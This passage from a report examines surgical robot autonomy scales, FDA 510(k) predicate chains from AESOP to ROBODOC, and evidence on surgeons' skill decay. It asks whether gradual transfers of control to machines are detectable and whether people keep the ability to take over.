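The dental robots can also differ within a level in how much they do themselves. Jorba‐Garcia and colleagues split Level 2 into semi-active robots, whose arm the surgeon places in the patient's mouth before drilling starts, and active robots, which reach the site themselves once someone has defined the path in and out. A clinic that replaces a semi-active robot with an active one delegates another subtask, but the level stays the same.

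### The same robot at different levels

Graders disagree even about the da Vinci. Attanasio and colleagues put it at Level 0, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, says most commercial systems are still at that level. Lee and colleagues, Petrella and Rizzo, and Gumbs and colleagues put robots of this kind at Level 1.

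This is mostly a difference in definitions, since everybody agrees that the surgeon controls every movement. Lee and colleagues reserve Level 0 for operations with no robot. But the difference matters to anyone looking for gradual change, because someone who read that commercial robots were mostly at Level 0, and then read a later review putting them mostly at Level 1, could easily conclude that the robots had become more autonomous. A fixed baseline is useful only if people apply the same scale at both dates.

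The disagreement about bone milling is more fundamental. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3 because its software designs a plan for each patient that the robot then carries out. Gumbs and colleagues call robotic bone milling a Level 4 action. They reason that once the surgeon has validated the plan and matched it to the patient's anatomy, the robot removes the bone in a programmed sequence, "under supervision but not by hand".

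Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic behaviour, which is predictable and allows only small adjustments, from autonomous behaviour, in which the machine makes a new plan when conditions change a lot. By that standard, a programmed milling sequence looks automatic, and if the surgeon supplied the plan, Level 2 would be easy to defend. Gumbs and colleagues accept that the autonomy in their examples is programmed rather than learned, but they still count it as autonomy because the machine does the cutting. The two groups disagree about what autonomy is, so more information about the robot wouldn't settle which level it belongs at.

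According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA has promoted the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015 to stress that the systems it clears have no autonomy. Lee and colleagues, however, rate seven of those systems above Level 1.

Some errors come from copying. Petrella and Rizzo write that the 6% of robots at Level 3 can perform tasks such as suturing by themselves, but Lee and colleagues found only three robots at that level, which mill bone, take biopsies and harvest hair.

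A hospital might require a second surgeon for any robot above Level 3. The bone-milling robot would be exempt if the hospital followed Lee and colleagues, but not if it followed Gumbs and colleagues. A supplier free to choose the scale could therefore keep the robot under the limit without changing it. Naming the scale in the rule would help, but writing the threshold in words would be better, such as "the surgeon has compared at least two plans before the robot cuts", because people can check whether that happened.

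Even a perfectly consistent grader would have trouble separating Level 3 from Level 4. Lee and colleagues define a Level 3 robot as one that proposes plans the surgeon can choose from or revise, and a Level 4 robot as one that picks the best plan for the surgeon to approve. A surgeon who always accepts the first plan from a Level 3 robot is using it as if it were at Level 4, but it would still be graded Level 3 because the robot itself hasn't changed.

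### When a chain of tasks gets a higher grade than its parts

Attanasio and colleagues classify a robot that performs one task as Level 2, and a robot that plans and performs a sequence of tasks as Level 4. A sequence can therefore have a higher grade than any single task in it.

Suppose an operation consists of ten tasks and a robot can do each at Level 2. The surgeon looks at the result of each task and then starts the next. Now an engineer adds a small program that starts each task when the previous one ends. The robot is no better at any of the tasks, and someone grading them one by one would still give each a 2. But the operation no longer pauses for the surgeon at the nine points between tasks. The system as a whole has moved towards Level 4, although it would also have to make the plan itself to meet the full definition.

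The result depends on what counts as one task. Lee and colleagues allow a Level 2 task to be anything from a few gestures to a coordinated sequence of many gestures. If the hospital describes the whole operation as a single task, the chain of ten could stay at Level 2.

### The gallbladder experiment

An experiment on gallbladder removal shows how hard it is to grade a real chain of tasks. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that carried out part of this operation on pig tissue outside the body, using a da Vinci robot that a surgeon would normally control by hand.

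*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the research, describes a system with two parts. Every three seconds, a planner processes recent camera images and issues an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. A second model turns the instruction into movements. Both learned by imitating recordings of people operating the robot.

The robot had to clip and cut the two tubes that connect to the gallbladder, usually a duct and an artery. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes the training data, divides this work into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder once, places six clips, makes two cuts, and returns its tool to the starting position eight times. Another team might leave out the returns and report nine tasks for the same work.

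The robot completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. People made no corrections, but they did load new clips and change the tools while the robot paused, which is normally a nurse's job. In a comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer.

The robot corrected itself about six times per operation on average, according to ZME Science. The project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the planner redirects it to one. According to the page, this ability matters because every task has to succeed, so longer procedures are more likely to fail. If each of 17 tasks succeeded independently 99% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 84% of the time. Raising that to 95% would require a success rate of about 99.7% on each task.

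The planner was less accurate than that, choosing the right next task 97% of the time and the right type of correction 70% of the time. However, it processed the scene again three seconds later, so a wrong instruction didn't necessarily make the operation fail.

Eight operations are too few to establish how reliable the robot is. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still complete eight in a row about 6% of the time. The setting was also easier than an operation on a living patient, because there was no bleeding or breathing movement. For the training data, people had already dissected the tissue so that both tubes were clearly visible. They had also judged which specimens were suitable, excluding about 10% because of unusual anatomy.

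Kim and colleagues describe the result as "step-level autonomy", which isn't one of the six levels. A single clip placement could already be graded Level 3, because the robot finds the right spot from the camera images. The whole chain could arguably be graded Level 4, because the robot goes through a sequence of tasks and picks each next one without asking anyone. But it learned the order of the tasks from people and didn't devise a plan for the operation, so careful graders could defend either level for the whole chain. The experiment therefore supports the idea that chaining tasks can raise a grade, but the uncertainty about the grade is as large as the rise.

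A later animal experiment left the decision to move between phases of the operation to a surgeon. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), an AI system completed the removal of the appendix in three of four live rabbits, including firing the electrical cutting instrument. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the system which phase it was in, and could take back control at any moment. In the three successful cases, the system was in control for between 15 and 34 seconds. The gallbladder robot chose when to change phases itself, and for someone tracking control, that difference is more informative than the number of tasks each robot performed.

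### Risk, frequency of use and the ability to take over

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that levels of autonomy are not levels of risk, because risk depends on the procedure. They rate the hair transplant robot at Level 3 and a da Vinci that a surgeon uses to remove a cancer at Level 1, yet a mistake in the cancer operation could do far more harm.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* proposes two extra five-point scales, for the complexity of the surroundings and of the task. Moving pegs on a training board is near the bottom of the task scale, and stopping acute bleeding is at the top. The scales would distinguish a robot that does an easy task alone from one that does a hard task alone. But they measure difficulty, and an easy task can be dangerous if it goes wrong.

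The count of 49 robots also leaves out how often surgeons use each one. A model that they have used ten times counts as much as the da Vinci, which they had used in more than 10 million procedures by 2022, on almost 7,000 machines. The 86% at Level 1 is a share of models, so it doesn't measure what share of operations involved any autonomy, or how often surgeons switch on the automatic functions they have. A hospital could go from using such a function in one operation out of ten to using it in every operation, with the same robot at the same level. This is probably the most serious gap for detecting a gradual transfer of control, because use can increase in this way without a new device or a new decision by a regulator.

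A robot's grade is little help in judging whether the surgeon could take over. Under Lee and colleagues' definitions, the machine gives her the option to intervene even at Levels 4 and 5, but using that option successfully depends on her. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers behind the gallbladder robot, told Science Friday that the surgeon would supervise and could always stop the robot and complete the procedure manually. Nobody had to intervene in the eight operations, so they provide no evidence of how well a surgeon would take over.

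Self-correction may make supervision harder. A surgeon who sees the robot make and fix half a dozen small mistakes in every operation has good reason to wait when she sees another. If the robot doesn't fix that one, she has less time to stop it. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that the robot's reaction time becomes important from Level 3 upwards, because the robot then has to recognise unexpected events and either deal with them or ask the surgeon to take over. None of the six levels includes a test of whether the surgeon is ready to take over when asked.

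## What device approval records show about small steps

The FDA's files show how robots change over time, whereas an autonomy grade describes a robot at one moment. A company that wants to sell a new or significantly altered device in the United States usually has to explain what is new about it and which existing device it resembles. The FDA publishes summaries of many of these applications, and those for surgical robots go back to the 1990s. They offer a test of whether a written record of each step helps people notice a gradual transfer of control.

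### Three routes to the American market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes, from low risk (Class I) to high risk (Class III), and exempts most Class I devices from review before sale. Most other devices take one of three routes to market. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) describes and criticises these routes.

In 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, one already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, but its technology can differ as long as the differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. Most of the evidence is a comparison of the two devices' performance. When Hines and colleagues wrote, only 10–15% of applications contained any clinical data.

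The FDA requires premarket approval for most Class III devices. The manufacturer has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, rather than by comparing it to a predicate. The evidence generally comes from clinical trials, normally a single study.

De Novo classification is for new kinds of device that have no suitable predicate but don't seem risky enough to need premarket approval. The FDA assesses the risk and assigns a class, and the device can then serve as a predicate for others. A magnetic brain stimulator for depression reached the market this way after the FDA refused to accept that it was equivalent to electroconvulsive therapy, which works by causing a seizure.

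Of the 49 robots that Lee and colleagues graded, 44 (90%) reached the market through 510(k) clearance and five through De Novo. Only 19 (39%) had clinical testing data. These included all three robots at Level 3 and three of the four at Level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1. The FDA seems to get more evidence about robots that do more by themselves, though only seven of the robots were above Level 1.

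The share with clinical data looks much lower if we count clearances instead of robots, since one robot can go through many clearances. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, cite a study of the ancestry of robotic surgical systems in which 7.3% of the clearances came with clinical data and 27.9% came with no supporting data.

### From a drug test to a cancer test

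A device that the FDA has cleared by 510(k) can serve as the predicate for a later one. Hines and colleagues describe one chain of such clearances. In 1995 the FDA cleared the Remedi HS system, which tests people for illegal drugs. In 2005 it cleared the BioPlex 2200 software as equivalent to Remedi. BioPlex helps doctors diagnose autoimmune disorders by comparing a patient's blood results with a database. In 2008 it cleared the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test as equivalent to BioPlex. Pathwork compares gene activity in a tumour of unknown origin with the patterns of 15 common tumours.

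All three use a computer to compare a sample with a database, but the cancer test has little else in common with the drug test. This is predicate creep, in which small differences between successive clearances add up to a large change. A fixed baseline would have required someone to compare the 2008 test with the 1995 one. They would then have had an obvious reason to ask for more evidence, because a mistake about where a cancer started can lead to the wrong treatment.

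The chain doesn't show that the cancer test was inaccurate. Hines and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate weaknesses, and they say they cannot estimate how common such cases are.

The choice of predicate also affects what a manufacturer has to prove. In a two-year trial run by a company called ReGen, a collagen implant for damaged knee cartilage failed to show a benefit on any of the three main clinical measures. ReGen then applied for 510(k) clearance on the grounds that the implant was a surgical mesh. It now had to show that the implant worked as a mesh rather than that it helped patients' knees, and the company said it could do this with tests of properties such as strength. The FDA rejected two applications, cleared the third in 2008, and in 2009 criticised its own handling of the case.

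### From a camera arm to a robot that cuts bone

The surgical robots form a longer chain, and their files bear directly on control. The chain starts with AESOP, a camera arm that the FDA cleared in 1993. NASA's *A Third Arm for the Surgeon* describes trials on patients in San Diego that year. The manufacturer added voice control in 1996. The consultancy Innolitics, which reproduces many FDA files, has the summary of this change. The predicate was the original AESOP, and the evidence was a set of tests against engineering and electrical safety standards. The summary classifies the robot under "Operating Room Table and Accessories".

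In 1997 the FDA cleared the first system from Intuitive Surgical, the company that makes the da Vinci. With this system, a surgeon at a console moved arms holding instruments that touched the patient's tissue. According to the file at Innolitics, the company cited AESOP and another positioning arm as predicates for precise movement, and ordinary hand-held instruments as predicates for the effect on tissue. The evidence came from bench tests. The FDA limited the clearance to a camera and four blunt instruments, so the robot could push tissue aside but not cut it.

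In July 2000, the FDA cleared the da Vinci to cut, cauterise and stitch. Its predicates were Intuitive's earlier system and standard surgical instruments, and this time the company also ran a randomised clinical trial. As a condition of clearance, the FDA's letter (available at Innolitics) stated that any future design change affecting the surgeon's ability to "personally and immediately intervene" would count as having a major impact on the intended use. Any change removing the surgeon from the patient's immediate vicinity would require a new application.

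This condition is a control threshold that applies however small the change from the old model is. But it protects only the surgeon's ability to intervene, so a change that made mistakes harder to notice or judge would not trigger it.

By November 2002 the da Vinci's approved uses included chest surgery and some operations in which surgeons open the heart. Intuitive Surgical's *510(k) Summary* (2002) cites the company's earlier systems as predicates and reports only bench tests. The FDA's letter for that clearance doesn't repeat the condition about intervening, though this doesn't prove the FDA had dropped it. In 2005, without new trials, the FDA cleared the robot for use in children. According to Innolitics' *Modification to Intuitive Surgical da Vinci Surgical System and Endoscopic Instruments*, the evidence was a risk analysis, experience with the robot and published studies.

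The largest change in who moves the instrument came with ROBODOC, which mills the thigh bone for a hip implant. The FDA cleared it in August 2008. Integrated Surgical Systems' *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) names three predicates: the da Vinci and two robots that, like ROBODOC, work from a scan and a plan made before the operation.

The summary compares the robots on six features. The da Vinci lacks the three that concern the scan and the plan, but shares the other three: robotic arms, software that controls them, and some way of lining the robot up with the patient. None of the six is about who directs the cutting during the operation, which is the biggest difference between ROBODOC and the da Vinci.

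The manufacturer nevertheless describes ROBODOC as working "under direct control by the surgeon". ECRI, which evaluates medical technology, says in its *Product Review* (2014) that the surgeon can pause or stop the robot but "cannot physically control" its actions. The 1996 summary for AESOP also puts the robot under the surgeon's "direct control", where the phrase meant that the camera went where she told it. The wording hardly changed in twelve years, but by 2008 it described a machine that cut bone by itself while the surgeon supervised.

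ROBODOC came with more evidence than most robots. The manufacturer reported tests on human cadavers and 20 greyhounds, and two American clinical trials in which patients' hip scores were equivalent to those after manual surgery. The trials are good evidence about hip outcomes, but the summary doesn't report whether surgeons noticed when the robot was going wrong or stopped it in time.

ROBODOC's successor, TSolution One, advanced in shorter steps. By October 2015 it prepared the hip socket as well as the thigh bone, as Innolitics' *TSolution One w/ACG surgical System* describes. Innolitics' *TSolution One Cup1 Surgical System* shows that the version cleared in September 2016 used a February 2016 version as its predicate. An FDA file shows that the March 2017 version used the September 2016 version as its predicate.

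In October 2019 the FDA cleared the robot for knees, with the 2017 version as predicate. The comparison table in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* marks most entries "same", including the surgeon's stop button. The manufacturer also ran a trial with 115 patients. None had any of seven listed complications, and 13% of the knees were more than three degrees off the planned alignment. The manufacturer compared this with 32% in published results for manual surgery, but that figure measured deviation from a neutral alignment, not from a plan, and the trial had no control group. The result supports the claim that the robot follows a plan accurately, but it can't show whether surgeons would recognise a bad plan.

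### What product codes detect

The FDA's legal categories hardly reflect these changes. Innolitics' *da Vinci SP Surgical System (SP1098); da Vinci E-200 Generator* reproduces a January 2026 clearance letter in which the FDA still classifies a da Vinci under "Endoscope And Accessories", a regulation that also covers bite blocks and pocket battery boxes. The FDA classifies ROBODOC and TSolution One as "stereotaxic instruments", which it defines as rigid frames for positioning probes in the brain or another part of the nervous system.

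Within each regulation, the FDA assigns narrower product codes, which group devices with the same intended use and similar technology. Lefkovich and Rothenberg used these codes to look for predicate creep without comparing the technical details of every device. They traced the predicates of the da Vinci Si, which the FDA cleared in 2009, then the predicates of those devices, and so on. A new code in the ancestry suggests that a new technology or use came in at that point. They then did the same with the broader regulatory descriptions.

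The full tree contains 50 different devices with 15 product codes, which fall under 11 regulatory descriptions. Many lines of descent run through the same devices, so the 50 appear 2,618 times. The ancestors include freezing devices, ultrasonic cutters and a surgical sponge. Five branches, each dominated by one or two codes, lead into a central group made up almost entirely of computer-controlled surgical systems.

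Lefkovich and Rothenberg conclude that a device can become much more complex in one step if it combines features from several familiar devices. They cite a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three features from different predicates. It went on sale without clinical testing and was later recalled because it shed particles. The FDA has since stopped accepting applications that use one predicate for the intended use and a different one for the technology. However, most of the large jumps in the da Vinci's ancestry didn't depend on that practice.

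We can use their list of devices to check whether the method would have caught the changes in the robots. AESOP and Intuitive's 1997 system share the code for general laparoscopes, although one moved a camera and the other moved instruments against tissue. The code changed in 2000, when the da Vinci began to cut, and ROBODOC has a third code. The method would therefore have flagged two of the three big steps. If it had used the regulatory descriptions instead, it would have caught only ROBODOC, because the other three all count as endoscopes.

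A change of code is also weak evidence about control. Lefkovich and Rothenberg didn't establish whether the FDA or the manufacturer chose each code, or whether codes changed for technical or administrative reasons. They stress that predicate creep can be harmless, and that some of it is necessary for devices to improve.

### Software changes that surgeons may not notice

Changes within a single product code are harder to find. In September 2021 the FDA cleared application K212747, which changed only the software of the da Vinci SP, a model that operates through a single opening. The file at Innolitics describes two new functions in the instrument control software, one that compensates when an instrument is under load and one that adjusts its grip. The manufacturer wanted more consistent performance in certain situations. The labelling and the user interface stayed the same.

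The predicate was the previous version of the same robot. The new version met the same test criteria, the manufacturer added tests for the new functions, and the FDA cleared it in 30 days. The new version probably gave surgeons more control, since an instrument that bends less under load goes closer to where the surgeon wants it. But the software now did slightly more between the surgeon's hand and the patient, and nothing on the console or in the labelling indicated this. A later version could correct her movements in ways she didn't want and still have the same product code and level of autonomy.

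Another clearance changed the da Vinci SP's labelling but not the robot itself. According to Innolitics, it added gallbladder removal, hernia repair and appendix removal to the permitted uses. The 2021 letter had required a warning that the robot's safety and effectiveness for general keyhole surgery had not been established. It also required a new application to change that warning, so the manufacturer had to return to the FDA before it could widen the use. A reviewer would have to check for both labelling and technical changes to catch this clearance and the 2021 one, which the labelling alone would not reveal.

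Some future software changes will not have their own file. Since the end of 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how it will deal with the risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The January 2026 da Vinci SP clearance is marked "No" in the field for such a plan in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

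These plans could help or hinder someone looking for gradual change. The manufacturer has to set limits before it makes any changes, which is better than judging each change only after the last one has become normal. The law also provides a fixed baseline, since only the version the FDA reviewed, without later changes made under the plan, can serve as a predicate. But a change like the one in 2021 might no longer leave a dated public file. Outsiders could then reconstruct the steps only if the manufacturer or the FDA published a record of the updates.

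### Family trees of other devices

Surgical meshes, which surgeons use to repair soft tissue, show how long a chain of device clearances can be. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Almost all the devices in the network descended from six meshes that were on sale before 1976, when Congress first required a general review of medical devices before sale. One of those six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

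The legal starting point is still 1976. In its letters for Intuitive's 1997 system and the 2021 da Vinci software, the FDA declares each device equivalent to devices sold before May 28, 1976, or to others that it has since reclassified. In practice, manufacturers compare their devices with recent ones. Only one of the new meshes directly cited a device from before 1976, and the average predicate had been on the market for about four and a half years. Zargar and Carr also found no public clinical data for any of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants.

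Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, also traced the ancestry of 2,721 devices of all kinds that the FDA cleared in 2020. Including the ancestors, the study covered 10,576 devices. Software compared each device's description and intended use with those of its predicate and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. The scores changed little between 2003 and 2020, and Pai suggests that the FDA's standard for equivalence hadn't changed either.

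That is mildly reassuring about each step, but we can't tell from it how far a device is from the start of its chain. Suppose each generation of a device keeps 90% of the previous one's features and never restores a dropped one. After seven generations, fewer than half of the original features are left, even though every device closely resembles its predicate.

Pai's figures for machines that deliver nitric oxide to patients show that looking only at the latest step can mislead. In one chain, the last two devices scored 0.97 and 0.96 for similarity to their predicates, but the two steps before them scored only 0.32 and 0.47. However, these scores compare wording rather than machines. A company can describe the same device in new words, or use old words for a device that works differently, as with "direct control" in the ROBODOC summary.

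### The case for 510(k), and what recalls can test

The strongest argument for 510(k) is that it brings useful devices to patients sooner and at lower cost. In 2006 the FDA averaged 54 days to review a 510(k) application and 283 days for premarket approval, according to Hines and colleagues. The January 2026 da Vinci SP clearance took 63 days, and Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* shows another clearance that took 12 days. If every modified clip or software correction needed its own clinical trial, manufacturers would make fewer improvements and patients would wait longer for them. Lee and colleagues add that the cost of premarket approval could keep smaller companies out of surgical robotics.

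Supporters also argue that few devices cleared this way prove dangerous enough to recall. The mesh data partly support this. Of the 400 predicate meshes that Zargar and Carr found, manufacturers had recalled only three, under 1%, for flaws in design or materials that caused serious harm. But the three had been on the market for up to five years, long enough to become predicates for other meshes. Of the 74 new meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 (16%) descended from at least one of them.

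Descent from a recalled mesh doesn't prove that the new mesh has the same flaw, since a manufacturer may have fixed it. Pai compared the most seriously recalled insulin pumps with pumps still on sale and found that their descriptions had little in common. But all the nitric oxide machines on the market descended from a device recalled for a design flaw. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a recalled predicate.

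The da Vinci's record shows why recall counts are hard to interpret. Lefkovich and Rothenberg list 98 recalls across the da Vinci Si and its ancestors, all in the middle of the FDA's three grades of severity. They also write that the da Vinci had been on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall. Both statements can be true, because a recall may involve only a correction, and a widely used product with many versions will have more of them. Comparing recall rates between 510(k) devices and those with premarket approval would also mislead, because devices that need premarket approval are riskier to begin with.

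Recalls are the wrong measure of whether control has shifted, because manufacturers recall devices that are defective or a risk to health. If a robot worked perfectly while surgeons stopped paying attention to its plans, nobody would have a reason to recall it.

### Why the files did not raise an alarm

Perhaps nobody raised an alarm because there was little cause for one. The files don't show that surgeons lost control, and the FDA noticed the biggest changes. It limited the first Intuitive system to blunt instruments and had trial data before it allowed the da Vinci to cut and ROBODOC to mill bone. A surgeon who accepts ROBODOC gives up control of the cutter's movement but can still choose the plan and press the stop button.

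But the FDA's procedure would not have detected that loss if it had occurred. Reviewers have to decide whether a new device is equivalent to its predicates, but nobody has to compare the latest robot with AESOP. Each file lists only the immediate predicates, so Zargar and Carr had to work back through the summaries one generation at a time. In 128 cases they couldn't identify the predicates. The summaries can also leave out relevant features. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose manufacturers advertised AI or machine learning that the FDA summaries didn't mention.

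Outsiders can object once a clearance is public. In February 2026, AJRC petitioned the FDA to withdraw or amend a clearance from two months earlier that had added a type of mastectomy to the da Vinci SP's uses (AJRC, 2026). The petitioners want data showing that the robotic operation is no worse than the alternative. Their complaint is about the evidence for one new use, which appears in a single file. A gradual transfer of control is harder to object to because it is spread across several files.

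A reader who compares the files can date each step, see which predicate and evidence the manufacturer relied on, and notice when a phrase such as "direct control" starts to cover something new. Like the autonomy grades, the files don't record how often surgeons use a function or whether they could finish the operation without it. The FDA could have raised the question of control in 2008 with one more row in ROBODOC's comparison table, showing who moves the instrument while it cuts. That row would have listed the surgeon for the da Vinci and the robot for ROBODOC.

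## Whether people keep the skills needed to take back a task

Takeover ability is the tested ability of the responsible people to do the delegated work themselves when the machine fails. A surgeon without it still has the right to intervene and can stop a surgical robot with a button, but she can't finish the operation herself.

Whether a person can still do a task herself affects when she will intervene. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal approves proposals she cannot judge because refusing gets her nothing. A surgeon who can do an operation by hand can stop the robot when she is merely suspicious, because she can finish the operation herself. If she has lost that skill, she has to wait until she is sure that carrying on would be worse than stopping with nobody able to finish.

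In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, arguing that overseeing them wears down the skills that oversight needs. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, adds that even when a regulation guarantees people the chance to intervene, they may not know when to.

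People may be unable to take back a task for different reasons. A surgeon who has used a robot for ten years may have forgotten how to operate by hand, which regular practice could have prevented. A trainee may never have learned, and would need teaching from the start. Another surgeon may remember how to operate but need twenty minutes to take over when the patient can wait only five. More practice might not help her much, but a better-rehearsed team or an earlier warning from the machine might.

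### Surgical skill after weeks or months without practice

In *Surgery and technical skill decay*, de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 studies of what happens to surgical skill when people take a break. These are some of the studies that tested people before and after:

| Who took part, and the task | Time without practice | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 16 urologists, robot simulator | 6 weeks | Slower, less accurate, more collisions between instruments |
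| 51 surgeons with no formal robot training, three robot exercises | 4 weeks, then retests at 8 and 12 weeks | Slower on all three at 4 weeks, no further slowing |
| 11 residents, robot exercises | 8 weeks, with regular simulator practice | Needle driving kept; two other exercises over 20% slower |
| 36 medical students, nine keyhole tasks | 6 or 11 weeks | No loss at 6 weeks; worse at the harder tasks at 11 |
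| 10 first-year residents, virtual keyhole task | 6 months, with monthly tests | Significant loss from the fourth month |
| 9 gynaecology trainees, simulated keyhole operation | 6 and 18 months | Kept at 6 months; back to the level before training at 18 |
| 46 US Navy medics, cutting an emergency airway in the neck | 6 or 12 months | 32% met the standard at 6 months, 14% at 12 |

Speed and accuracy fade first, so a surgeon who is getting out of practice could still pass an untimed test even though she is already too slow for an emergency.

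Skill at harder tasks also fades more. In one study in the review, ten junior trainees practised two tasks on a simulator until they stopped improving, and came back later for a second session. Their scores combined errors and time. Their first score after the break was 23% worse than their last score before it on the simpler task, and 81% worse on a task that needed both hands to work together. The trainees improved their scores on the harder task by 54% within the second session, so the 81% figure doesn't mean they had lost four-fifths of the skill.

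Some studies found no loss. According to *Assessing the learning curve associated with a novel flexible robot*, people's skill with that robot had not significantly declined after several months of disuse. The review also describes orthopaedic residents who rehearsed a knee repair 12 times and kept the skill for six months, even those who didn't practise. In another trial, novices got slightly worse on a simulator over five months but did as well as before when operating on a live pig. Simulator scores may therefore exaggerate how much worse someone would be in a real operation.

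Most of the samples are small, with fewer than 50 participants in 34 of the 41 studies. A bigger problem is that most participants were students or trainees who had learned a task over a few days or weeks. Someone who hands an operation to a robot after doing a thousand by hand probably forgets more slowly. The urologists in the table provide some of the best evidence on this because nine of the 16 were experts, and the experts lost less accuracy than the trainees. But they were away from the robot for only six weeks. The gynaecology study also tested ten consultants, whose performance held steady, but they were operating every day.

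Asking people whether they have lost a skill is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Balancing the scales* (2026), 19 residents rated their own robotic skill some time after a training course, and nine thought it had declined. Both residents who had done between one and five robotic operations since the course reported a decline. Of the three who had done none, two reported no change. With so few people this may be chance, but we would also expect it if people notice a decline only when they use the skill.

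Short refreshers help a lot. In one group of 42 residents in the review, 86% needed retraining in tying a knot inside the body six to eight months after learning it. After retraining, 48% needed it again at the next test, about a year after the original course. One programme retested residents every six months, retrained those who failed, and reported 92% retention over two years. Joosten, Hillemans and colleagues (*The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, 2022) randomly assigned doctors to practise at home every two weeks or not at all. Those who practised kept their level, while the others had got worse by three months and worse still by six.

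The Navy medics' situation is the closest to having to take back a task, because cutting an emergency airway is rare and urgent. Without a refresher, only 14% of medics met the standard at 12 months. In a separate group that had one refresher session, 60% met it at 24 months, but 40% still failed.

### Surgeons who never learn the open operation

When a robotic or keyhole operation goes badly, the surgeon may have to finish it as an open operation, through a large incision. She can only do this well if she has learned the open version. As hospitals do more robotic and keyhole operations, trainees have fewer open ones to learn on.

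Trainees may not learn much in robotic surgery either. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane spent two years comparing robotic and open surgery at five sites, and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery the senior surgeon needs help, so trainees take part early and do more as they improve. A surgeon at a robot's console can do most of the work alone, and the trainees Beane studied had far less to do.

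Beane found that only a minority of the robotic trainees became competent, and they did so partly by going around the approved way of learning. They specialised in robotics early at the expense of general training, rehearsed away from patients, and took on difficult work with little supervision. Early specialisation matters most for conversion, because a trainee can become good with the robot by giving up some of the experience she would need to operate without it. Beane's fieldwork explains how this happens, but he didn't test whether these trainees could finish an operation by hand.

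Surgeons get some practice at open surgery when they have to convert a less invasive operation to an open one, but this happens less often with robots. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* reports that surgeons in the ROLARR trial converted 8.1% of robotic operations and 12.2% of laparoscopic (keyhole) ones, a difference that could have been chance. In the REAL trial, they converted 1.7% and 3.9%. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Perioperative outcomes of robotic-assisted vs. conventional laparoscopy for colorectal cancer resection*, found that conversion was 38% less likely with a robot in colon surgery and 56% less likely in rectal surgery.

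Fewer conversions to open surgery are good for patients, but they also give surgeons less practice at converting. At the REAL trial's rates, a surgeon who does 50 rectal cancer operations a year would convert about two with keyhole instruments and fewer than one with a robot.

A falling conversion rate is ambiguous in the same way as a falling override rate. The robot may be making difficult operations easier, or the surgeon may be sticking with it because she no longer trusts herself to operate without it. The trials support the first explanation, because they compared robotic and keyhole surgery over the same period. A hospital that only tracks the fall in its own rate over ten years can't tell which explanation is right.

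Patients do worse after a conversion. *An artificial intelligence-designed predictive calculator of conversion* compared 2,825 converted colon cancer operations with 23,721 that surgeons completed as planned. Within 30 days, 2.8% of patients had died after converted operations, compared with 1.4% after the others. Patients whose operations were converted also stayed in hospital a day longer, and the tissue removed from them more often had cancer at its edge (5.5% compared with 2.4%).

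Surgeons convert the hardest cases, so this doesn't show that they were out of practice. *Advancements and outcomes of robotic-assisted surgery in pediatric patients* reports that conversions in children's cancer surgery mostly resulted from altered anatomy, often after earlier treatment, and seldom from emergencies. To isolate the effect of skill, researchers would have to compare conversions of similar difficulty by surgeons who had and hadn't recently done open operations.

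### Colonoscopy on days without AI

The best-known evidence that AI weakens an expert's skill comes from a Polish study of colonoscopies, which doctors use to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who had begun using such a system performed without it.

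Four Polish centres introduced the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021. A random schedule then determined which days it was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the AI arrived, to let the doctors get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

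The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres. After adjustment for differences between the patients, including age and sex, the odds of detection were 31% lower.

The doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths. They found about the same number of advanced adenomas per procedure (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the number of cancers they found rose from six to eight, though both are too rare for the study to rule out a real change.

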